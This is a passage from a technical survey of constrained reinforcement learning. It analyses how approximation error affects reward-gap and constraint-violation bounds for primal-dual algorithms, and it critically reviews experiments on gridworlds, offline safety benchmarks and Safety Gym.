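Tian and colleagues state the same order in ω for the reward and violation bounds, but only because their proof drops a factor of (1−γ)ξ that the violation lemma from the simulator section provides. Restoring it leaves 1/ξ only in the misfit term of the reward gap. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, the violation bound is then 1% of the reward bound.

A small slack can instead loosen the violation bound in the part of the error that vanishes with more iterations. For a finite table of states, Ding and colleagues bound the reward gap by 7/((1−γ)²√N) and the violation by (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1−γ)²√N). With ξ = 0.1, the violation bound is almost three times the reward bound. It is larger because it must cover the case where the multiplier climbs from zero to as high as its cap U, which takes longer when the slack is small.

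These comparisons concern upper bounds, and the actual violation can be larger than the actual reward loss. In the tree with a hidden utility from the previous section, the violation is nearly 0.5 although the learner loses no reward.

In a problem with a single decision, the same error can damage either reward or constraint satisfaction. The safe action has utility 0.55 and reward 0, the fast action has utility 0.45 and reward 1, and the utility threshold is 0.5. The best feasible policy picks each action half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5. Here ξ = 0.05 and λ* = 10.

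- If the learner underestimates both utilities by 0.04, it picks the safe action 90% of the time. It earns 0.1, which is a loss of 0.4, and has a surplus of 0.04.
- If it overestimates both by 0.04, it picks the safe action only 10% of the time. It earns 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the best feasible policy, and violates the constraint by 0.04.

The reward changes by λ* times the error. A bound that covers both cases therefore needs a factor of order 1/ξ for the reward but not for the violation, at least if the learner aims at the original threshold. But when the learner overestimates utility, only the violation gets worse.

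### Two rates for one algorithm

The first analysis of NPG-PD, *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), proved a slower rate for violation than for reward, but only for general policy classes. In that setting, after N iterations, the bound on the reward gap shrinks like 1/√N and the bound on violation like 1/N^(1/4). With a finite table of states, both shrink like 1/√N. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 iterations at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower one.

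The slower rate comes from how the proof handles the duality gap that a restricted policy class can open. For general classes, the 2020 paper leaves the multiplier uncapped and bounds its final value λ_N instead of using the violation lemma. As in the online setting, the average violation is at most λ_N/(ηN), which is λ_N/√N for the step size η = 1/√N. The proof has to allow every policy in the sequence to earn more than π* by a constant amount, so λ_N² can grow like √N. The multiplier can then reach order N^(1/4), and dividing by √N gives the rate 1/N^(1/4).

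The misfit had the opposite effect. With ε_approx and ρ as in the section on restricted policy classes, the 2020 bounds contain the terms

√( ρ·ε_approx/(1−γ)³ ) for the reward gap,

( 4ρ·ε_approx/((1−γ)³N) )^(1/4) for the violation.

For γ = 0.9 and ρ·ε_approx = 10⁻⁶, the reward term is 0.032 regardless of the number of iterations N. The violation term is 0.025 after 10,000 iterations and 0.0025 after 100 million. Ding and colleagues concluded that approximation error affects the violation less than it affects the reward gap.

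That conclusion depends on the theorem's use of one fixed ε_approx for the combined signal r + λg at every multiplier the algorithm reaches, although λ has no cap. If the learner's utility values are off by e_c, the combined values are off by about λ·e_c. If we repeat the calculation with this error and ignore the terms that depend on the policy's step size, the multiplier is at most about 2√N·e_c plus a term of order N^(1/4). The average violation is then at most about 2e_c plus a term that shrinks as N grows, so the approximation error no longer disappears from the bound.

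Ding and colleagues' later analysis, published in a journal in 2025, caps the multiplier at U and fits reward and utility separately. The violation lemma then applies, and the vanishing parts of both bounds shrink like 1/√N for both log-linear and general policies. The number of sampled trajectories needed for accuracy ε falls from order 1/ε⁶ to order 1/ε⁴. Ding and colleagues attribute the earlier, sub-optimal rate to the standard technique they had used to bound the violation. The slower rate therefore came from the first proof and its uncapped multiplier, not from function approximation. The tradeoff is that the newer violation bound contains a misfit term that does not shrink with N.

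Other algorithms have better bounds for violation than for reward. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a method by Wei and colleagues for linear CMDPs has a regret bound of Õ(√(d³H⁴K)) and a hard violation bound of Õ(√(dH²K)), which is smaller by a factor of dH. Both bounds assume that the linear model fits exactly.

### When utility is harder to fit than reward

The later analysis also shows what happens if the two signals have different errors. Let err_r and err_c be the average errors of the fitted values over the state-action pairs that π* visits, with c for the constraint. After many iterations, the bounds become

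err_r/(1−γ) + 2·err_c/((1−γ)²ξ) for the reward gap,

ξ·err_r + 2·err_c/(1−γ) for the violation.

In both bounds, the utility error has 2/((1−γ)ξ) times the weight of the reward error, a ratio equal to the cap U. For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the ratio is 20. If both errors are 0.001, the reward bound is 0.21 and the violation bound is 0.021. Increasing the reward error tenfold raises them to 0.30 and 0.03, while increasing the utility error tenfold instead raises them to 2.01 and 0.201. A poor fit to the utility therefore weakens the reward and violation guarantees by the same factor.

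The simulator bounds change in the same way. Suppose the values of every policy are linear to within ω_r for the reward and ω_c for the utility. The factor (1+U)ω becomes ω_r + U·ω_c, and the bounds are of order

√d·(ω_r + U·ω_c)/(1−γ) for the reward gap,

√d·(ω_r/U + ω_c)/(1−γ) for the violation.

Rare unsafe events are one reason to expect ω_c to be larger than ω_r. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.5 in situations that make up 0.1% of the data and never crashes elsewhere. A function class that cannot tell these situations from the rest predicts a crash probability of 0.0005 everywhere, so a policy that often enters them would look almost perfectly safe. The root-mean-square error is only 0.016, but the largest error is almost 0.5. Separating the dangerous situations would lower the mean squared error by 0.00025, so a standard regression only weakly favors doing so.

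Constraints on rare events also leave little slack. Let the utility be 1 for an episode without a crash and 0 otherwise, and allow one crash per 1,000 episodes, so that b = 0.999. Utility cannot exceed 1, so the slack ξ is at most 0.001. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound on λ* is at least 1,000. An error of 0.001 is negligible for the reward, but for the utility it is at least as large as the slack. Rescaling the utility does not help, because it changes the error and the slack by the same factor.

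### Choosing which bound absorbs the error

By moving its threshold, a learner can shift the effect of a utility error between reward and violation. The calculation below adapts the black-box argument that Liu and colleagues use for their simulator method, but with separate errors for the two signals. Suppose the solver returns a policy within f_r + λf_c of the best for r + λg, and the evaluator's utility estimate is off by at most f_c. Then

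V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) ≤ f_r + λ_k·( V̂_g(π_k) − b + 2f_c ).

Let the learner aim at the threshold b′ = b + s·f_c for some number s ≥ −2. The bracket equals V̂_g(π_k) − b′ plus (2+s)·f_c. Over many iterations, the multiplier updates keep the average of λ_k·(V̂_g(π_k) − b′) from exceeding zero by more than a vanishing amount. If the multiplier stays below its cap, they also keep the average estimated utility from falling below b′, up to another vanishing amount. The mixture policy therefore satisfies

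reward gap ≤ f_r + (2+s)·U·f_c,

violation ≤ max{ 0, (1−s)·f_c }.

The multiplier stays below its cap if the step size is small and (4+2s)·f_c + (1−γ)ξ·f_r < ξ. The proof compares each policy with the safest one, as in the online setting.

The table gives both bounds for γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and f_r = 0.01.

| Threshold | Reward gap, f_c = 0.01 | Violation, f_c = 0.01 | Reward gap, f_c = 0.05 | Violation, f_c = 0.05 |
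|---|---|---|---|---|
| b − 2f_c | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| b | 0.41 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.05 |
| b + f_c | 0.61 | 0 | 3.01 | 0 |

With the loosened threshold, multiplying the utility error by five also multiplies the violation bound by five but leaves the reward bound unchanged, so violation degrades faster than reward. With the tightened threshold, the utility error worsens only the reward bound, which grows by U units for each unit of violation avoided. The reward error f_r affects only the reward bound in this analysis, whereas in the analysis of NPG-PD it also adds a small term to the violation.

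### The limit for zero violation

For the tightened threshold b + f_c, the condition on the cap becomes 6f_c + (1−γ)ξ·f_r < ξ, so the utility error f_c must stay below about ξ/6. The theorem of Liu and colleagues, which assumes a single error f for both signals, has the same limit. Its reward bound, 16f/((1−γ)ξ), worsens smoothly as f grows and becomes uninformative once f passes ξ/16, because it then exceeds the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ). The guarantee of zero violation still holds beyond that point but ends at f = ξ/6.

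Any learner that has only its estimates faces some limit of this kind. Suppose it must choose among 100 actions with the same reward. One action has utility b + 0.1, and the other 99 have utility b + 0.1 − 2e. The learner estimates b + 0.1 − e for every action, so each estimate is off by exactly e, and because the estimates are all equal, they don't help it choose. However it divides its probability among the actions, at least one gets no more than 1%, and that one may be the good action. The learner's expected utility is then at most b + 0.1 − 1.98e.

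Choosing at random satisfies the constraint for e up to about 0.05, half the slack of 0.1. No choice can rule out a violation of about 0.02 at e = 0.06, or about 0.1 at e = 0.1. The reward gap is zero throughout. Above e of about 0.05, the unavoidable violation grows steadily from zero, so only the yes-or-no guarantee changes abruptly. A learner could also try each of 100 actions, but not the exponentially many actions in the previous section's lower bounds.

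### Hard violation

The policies in the background section whose utility alternates between b + 0.1 and b − 0.1 accumulate hard violation but no soft violation, and they can also have zero regret. Suppose one action has reward 1 and utility 0, another has reward 0 and utility 1, and b = 0.5. The best feasible policy then earns a reward of 0.5 per episode. If the learner picks the second action with probability 0.6 in odd episodes and 0.4 in even ones, its reward alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. After 10,000 episodes, the regret and the soft violation are both zero, while the hard violation is 500. Regret lets better and worse episodes cancel, as soft violation does, so part of the difference between regret and hard violation comes from their definitions.

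Randomising before each episode removes this hard violation. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) replaces a fixed rotation among several policies with a random draw with suitable probabilities, and obtains a violation of order √K without cancellation between episodes. If the learner in the example flips a fair coin to choose between its two policies, its expected utility before every episode is exactly b, and the hard violation is zero, but about half the episodes still run the policy with utility 0.4. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) instead imposes the constraint at every step of every episode and adds up the violations without cancellation, so they count even when the policy is chosen at random.

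A misfit can make hard violation grow with every episode even if the learner believes that it always meets the threshold. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) splits hard violation into an estimation error and an estimated violation. Written for a utility, the inequality is

Hard violation(K) ≤ Σ_k max{ 0, V̂_g(π_k) − V_g(π_k) } + Σ_k max{ 0, b − V̂_g(π_k) }.

The paper bounds the estimation error with standard arguments for linear problems. But if a misfit makes the learner overestimate its utility by x in every episode, the error adds up to xK over K episodes. As with OPDOP, the multiplier cannot respond to a shortfall that does not appear in the estimates. Errors that change sign would partly cancel in the soft violation, but every overestimate still counts in this bound.

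### How a constant bias uses up the safety margin

Some algorithms prevent violations with a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study problems with finitely many states. One of their algorithms tightens the constraint in episode k by an amount proportional to 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. Over K episodes, its regret is of order √K, and its soft violation stays below a constant that does not depend on K.

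A constant bias would eventually exceed such a margin. Suppose the part of the margin left after sampling error is 1/√k in episode k, and a misfit makes the learner overestimate its utility by 0.01. If the learner keeps its estimated utility exactly at the tightened threshold, its true utility is b + 1/√k − 0.01. It satisfies the constraint for the first 10,000 episodes, so a short training run would not reveal the problem, but it violates the constraint in every later episode. After a million episodes, the soft violation is about 8,000 and the hard violation about 8,100.

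The learner could add a constant allowance for the misfit to its margin, but it can then lose reward instead of violating the constraint. Another algorithm in the same paper starts from a known safe policy and, with high probability, never violates the constraint. It runs the safe policy until a cautious estimate of that policy's cost is less than halfway from the true cost to the limit. Suppose the true cost is 0.1 below the limit and the estimate includes a permanent allowance of 0.05 for the misfit. Even if the estimate is otherwise exact, it never falls below the halfway point, so the learner runs the safe policy forever. It commits no violations, but its regret grows in every episode by the difference in reward between the safe policy and π*.

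## Experiments on approximation error and constraint violation

The bounds describe the worst problem in a class, whereas experiments show how a learner behaves on a few particular problems. In small artificial problems, researchers can set the approximation error and observe its effect. In deep-learning benchmarks, they can measure reward and cost but usually don't know how closely the networks can represent the true values. They therefore may not be able to tell whether a high cost comes from approximation error, too little training or an unsuitable algorithm.

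### Small problems with adjustable features

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an early controlled test that concerned only reward. The test problem, called deep sea, is a grid with N rows and N columns. The learner moves down one row per step, to the left or right, and reaches a treasure only if it always goes right. Random movement would need about 2^N episodes to find the treasure. The paper's algorithm draws a random value function that is plausible given the data, then takes the best action according to that function.

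Osband and colleagues constructed M random features per row that could represent the optimal value function exactly, then added Gaussian noise with variance ψ to the feature values. They ran the learner for 5,000 episodes with N = 20 and 20 random seeds per noise level. A little noise did little harm, but regret rose sharply once the noise passed a threshold, which was higher with more features. With M = 40 the noise made almost no difference, because each row has at most 40 state-action pairs and 40 random features can therefore represent any function on it exactly, however noisy they are.

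The noise level limits ω for the optimal value function. If the original weight vector for a row has length 1, the noise changes its prediction at each of the 40 pairs by a random amount with standard deviation √ψ. The largest of these changes is at most about 3√ψ on average. Another weight vector may fit better, so ω can be smaller than this.

When N = 20, random movement would find the treasure within 5,000 episodes only about 0.5% of the time. A learner with bad features may therefore never reach the reward, and regret over 5,000 episodes cannot distinguish a permanent loss from a very long delay in finding it.

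*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) introduced a primal-dual method called Coin-Betting Politex (CBP) and compared it with gradient descent-ascent and CRPO on a small constrained gridworld, using features of different dimensions. The features came from tile coding, which divides the state space into overlapping tiles and gives each tile one feature. The methods estimated action values from 300 samples per state-action pair. CBP's reward gap shrank fastest at every feature dimension tested.

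The comparison is weak evidence of how violation depends on the misfit. It shows each algorithm at its best hyperparameters, and in the tabular version of the experiment "best" meant the smallest reward gap among settings whose violation lay between −0.25 and 0. Negative values are surpluses, so this selection removed every setting that broke the constraint. If a bad function class left each setting with only a 10% chance of meeting the constraint, at least one of 30 settings would pass about 96% of the time. The selection also requires measuring the true violation, which a deployed learner may be unable to do.

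Changing the number of features d changes both d and ω in the paper's violation bound. For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the bound's misfit term is 41(1+√d)ω. Going from 25 to 100 features raises 1+√d from 6 to 11, so the bound improves only if ω falls by more than 45%. To test this prediction, an experiment would have to report ω as well as d. The paper's "environment misspecification" test changes the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 or 0.8 and keeps the old hyperparameters, so it provides no evidence about the function class.

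CBP's theory scales the updates by the largest gradient that could occur, which grows with U. This limit was so loose that following it gave poor results, so for the multiplier update the experiments used a scale based on the gradients observed so far. The worst-case constants in the bounds were therefore far from typical in these problems.

Lu and colleagues tested their regularised primal-dual method only in tabular settings, so their experiments have no approximation error. In a bandit with two actions and a threshold of 0.7, NPG-PD kept oscillating while their method settled on a single policy. They also used a constrained deep sea problem with 25 states, γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 9.99. Utility cannot exceed 10, so the slack is at most 0.01 and the cap U is at least 2,000. Tabular methods can handle such a small slack, but with restricted features this problem would severely test the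 constrained bounds.

### Pretrained features and fixed data

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied policy evaluation without a constraint in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. They took features from networks trained on the same task and fitted linear value estimates to fixed data that included transitions from other policies. Errors grew substantially even when the data differed only moderately from what the evaluated policy would have produced. This happened even though features from a trained network might be expected to fit much better than random or tile-coded ones.

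The error grows similarly in the two-state example from the background section. It increases by 8% per round of fitting, so 100 rounds would make it about 2,200 times as large. The experiments do not show how much of the growth they measured came from incompleteness and how much from poor coverage, because the two interact in each regression.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that Bellman error is a poor guide to the accuracy of value estimates, so checking it may not detect such failures. One reason is that errors in successive states can cancel. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 10 in every state has a Bellman error of only 10 − 0.99·10 = 0.1. An estimate that is wrong by 0.1 in every state, with the sign alternating from each state to the next, has a Bellman error of 0.1 + 0.99·0.1 = 0.199, about twice as large, although its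 value error is 100 times smaller.

Missing data cause a separate problem. Suppose the data contain a transition from state A to state B but no transition out of B. A function can give B any value and still have zero Bellman error on the data, as long as its value for A is consistent with that choice. If the function predicts cost, its value for B can be low even when B leads to a crash.

The first effect alone can hide a large constraint violation. A cost estimate that is 10 too low everywhere has a Bellman error of 0.1 per step, which may look small compared with the noise in the targets. If the cost limit is 20, a policy that appears to meet it exactly has a true cost of 30.

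### Offline safety benchmarks

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* tested its method, PDOCRL, on eight simulated control tasks from the BulletGym benchmark. A ball, car, drone or ant-like robot has to run or circle while keeping its cost below a limit. The fixed datasets combine trajectories from several safe-learning policies. Each task had nine training runs, with three random seeds for each cost limit of 20, 40 and 80. Each final PDOCRL policy ran for 10 evaluation episodes.

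The reported cost is the measured cost divided by the limit, so values up to 1 satisfy the constraint. Reward is scaled by the lowest and highest values for each task. The table gives averages over all eight tasks.

| Method | Approach | Reward | Cost / limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | imitates all the data | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| BC-Safe | imitates safe trajectories only | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| CDT | transformer conditioned on reward and cost | 0.68 | 1.04 |
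| BCQ-Lag | value learning with a multiplier | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| BEAR-Lag | value learning with a multiplier | 0.48 | 3.80 |
| CPQ | value learning with cautious cost estimates | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| COptiDICE | density ratios | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| PDOCRL | density ratios and value learning | 0.30 | 0.30 |

PDOCRL was the only method with an average cost below the limit on every task, but it also had the lowest average reward. Its reward averaged 0.63 on four tasks (BallRun, CarRun, BallCircle and CarCircle) and about −0.03 on the other four, including AntCircle, where both reward and cost were zero. Meeting the constraint is weak evidence of good value estimates if the policy hardly attempts the task.

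Average cost can also be below the limit when some individual values exceed it. The normalised cost was 0.84 ± 1.01 in DroneRun and 0.86 ± 0.82 in BallRun. If every value lay between 0 and the limit of 1, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.37 in DroneRun and 0.35 in BallRun. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, some values in both tasks must therefore have exceeded the limit.

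The comparison with BC-Safe is informative because imitation does not need a value function. BC-Safe had a higher average reward than PDOCRL, and its average cost was below the limit, though it exceeded the limit on some tasks. Apart from BC-All, the two methods with the highest costs both learn value functions and adjust a multiplier. This pattern is consistent with the theoretical concern about errors in estimated utility, but the methods differ in too many other ways to attribute it to approximation error. The baseline results also come from an earlier benchmark paper that used some different seeds and 20 evaluation episodes instead of 10.

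In one closer comparison, the rest of the implementation stayed the same, but the algorithm first learned density ratios and then extracted a policy from them. Average reward fell from 0.30 to −0.22 and normalised cost rose from 0.30 to 1.96. In CarRun, reward fell from 0.80 to −0.59 and cost rose from 0.11 to 4.63. In DroneRun, however, the extracted policy had the lower cost, 0.35 against 0.84. The experiment shows that the extra extraction step can considerably worsen performance, but it does not measure the size of the misfit.

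The implementation departs from the theorem in several ways:

- Neural networks with two hidden layers replace function classes that contain the required action values and density ratios exactly.
- Gradient steps replace the optimisation procedures with proved regret bounds.
- The density ratio cannot exceed 10, so the class excludes the optimal policy's ratio if that policy visits some pair more than 10 times as often as the data do.
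- The learner returns its final policy instead of a mixture.
- The Slater margin is set to 1 for every task, without an estimate of the true slack.

The implementation also changes the objective. In the theory, the objective contains the value from the starting state, but the implementation averages the value over all states in a batch of data. Even with exact action values, the learner would control the average expected cost from states in the data, which can be higher or lower than the cost of a whole episode. Training also discounts future cost with γ = 0.99, whereas the benchmark compares the undiscounted total cost with the limit.

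### Learned features in Safety Gym

Zhou and colleagues tested their soft-violation algorithm on a small scheduling problem and a neural version on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In the scheduling problem, the learner has up to nine pending jobs and decides at each of 10 steps whether to submit some. It must clear at least four jobs on average. In a single run, the algorithm had higher regret but much lower violation than a similar learner that ignores the constraint. Its regret and violation were of the same order as those of a method with known features.

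The Safety Gym test comes closer to isolating the effect of the function class. The two learners used the same constrained training method, except that one's value networks took a learned representation of states and actions and the other's took the raw inputs. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three seeds after one million steps.

| Task | Return, raw inputs | Return, learned features | Cost, raw inputs | Cost, learned features |
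|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | −1.38 ± 0.58 | −0.14 ± 0.03 | 27.85 ± 18.99 | 16.45 ± 12.69 |
| PointPush1 | −1.40 ± 0.60 | −0.17 ± 0.12 | 32.17 ± 14.66 | 12.13 ± 6.95 |
| PointPush2 | −1.40 ± 0.71 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | 13.00 ± 8.17 | 10.90 ± 3.85 |

Learned features improved average return and average cost on all three tasks, but the evidence is stronger for return. The differences in return are 3.3 to 3.7 times their standard errors. For cost, the ratios are 0.9, 2.1 and 0.4, so only PointPush1 gives much evidence of a reduction. All the returns are still negative.

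Zhou and colleagues give no numerical cost limit for these runs, so readers cannot calculate the violation. With a limit of 25, the learned features would satisfy the constraint on average in all three tasks, while the raw inputs would satisfy it only in PointPush2. With a limit of 10, neither would satisfy it in any task. They describe the table as their completed positive results, so it cannot show how often learned features fail to help.

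Their theorem assumes a finite class that contains the true transition model, an exact maximum-likelihood fit and exact planning. The neural version trains its representation on small batches with a different objective and improves the policy by gradient steps. Its policy objective has an entropy term but no exploration bonus, and its multiplier has no cap. The evaluation uses a deterministic policy, although the best policy in a constrained problem may need to randomise. The Safety Gym results do not include their separate algorithm for hard violation.

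### Predicted cost and realised cost

To show whether a learner's own estimates indicated that its policy was unsafe, an experiment has to compare the predicted cost with the cost measured in actual runs. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* for methods that reuse data from earlier policies. They found that such methods can substantially underestimate cost and then violate the constraint. Their remedy uses the uncertainty of the estimate to keep the policy in a region that is more likely to be safe.

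Selecting actions by their estimated cost can by itself lead to underestimated costs. Suppose 10 actions have the same true cost and the learner's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. The lowest estimate is on average about 1.5σ below the true cost. A policy that favors actions with low predicted cost therefore tends to choose those whose cost the learner has underestimated. If the multiplier is updated using the same estimates, it stops rising too early.

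The neural method of Zhou and colleagues has a related weakness. It trains two networks to predict cost and uses the lower prediction when updating the policy. Taking the lower of two reward estimates is a common way to prevent overestimation, but for cost the lower estimate is optimistic. If the networks' errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lower prediction is on average 0.56σ too low.

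The bias matters most where the two networks disagree. Suppose a familiar action has a true cost of 8 and σ = 1, while an unfamiliar one has a true cost of 12 and σ = 10. The average predictions are about 7.4 and 6.4, so the more dangerous action looks safer. Updating the multiplier with the measured cost of complete episodes gives the method some protection, as in the feedback argument for online learning, but a larger multiplier cannot correct the order of the two actions.

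PDOCRL also takes the lower of two estimates, but its networks estimate the value of the combined signal, which can be written as reward plus λ times utility, so the lower estimate is conservative about both. The papers on PDOCRL and on the Safety Gym method report realised cost but not its difference from the learned predictions, so the size of either effect cannot be determined from them.

Measuring this difference takes many episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average of 10 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 1,600 episodes. Rare accidents are even harder to measure, because an accident with a probability of 1% per episode has about a 40% chance of never occurring in 90 evaluation episodes.

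### Estimating ω and ε_BE from samples

Neither of these deep-learning studies measures ω or ε_BE. Finitely many samples could at best give a lower bound on ω, because ω is the largest error over all state-action pairs and all policies. With linear features, one could pick some policies, estimate their action values at some pairs from repeated runs, and find for each policy the weights with the smallest maximum error on those pairs. Apart from sampling noise, the largest of these errors cannot exceed ω. Adding pairs or policies can only raise the bound.

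The bound can be far too low. With only d pairs whose feature vectors are linearly independent, the weights can fit every value exactly, so the measured misfit is zero whatever ω is. A standard property of linear programs implies that some set of d+1 pairs has the same misfit as the complete problem, but random sampling may never find that set.

The error of a trained network does not give even a lower bound on the approximation error of its function class. A large error may mean that training failed to find good weights. To show that the class is inadequate, one would have to rule out all other weights, and there is no reliable way to do this for neural networks. Even if the error is small, the network may fit badly at state-action pairs or for policies outside the sample.

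Small tabular problems are an exception, because ω can be computed exactly. For two policies that differ in only one state, the value functions of all policies between them lie on a line segment, and the distance from this segment to a linear function class is largest at one of the ends. Repeating this argument state by state shows that some deterministic policy attains ω. The constrained deep sea problem of Lu and colleagues has 25 states and two actions, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, deterministic policies, so ω could be found by solving one linear program for each. Their cliff problem, with 21 states and four actions, already has about 4 trillion.

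ε_BE needs a search over functions instead of policies. For any function f in the class, the distance between its Bellman update and the class is a lower bound on ε_BE. In a simulator with deterministic transitions, a single step reveals the update at a pair exactly. With random transitions, this takes several next states from the same pair, which fixed datasets rarely contain. With a neural network, finding the closest function in the class is again the obstacle.

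Averaged errors are easier to bound from above than the largest error. Suppose the misfit is negligible at 100,000 independent pairs from one policy's visits. Then, with 95% confidence, it is not negligible on at most about 0.003% of that policy's visits. If the misfit can never exceed 10, its average fourth power is at most about 0.3, which gives an ω of about 0.74 in Li and Yang's averaged sense. The largest error could still be 10. The averaged bound also applies only to the policy that produced the sample, whereas Li and Yang's condition must hold for every policy.
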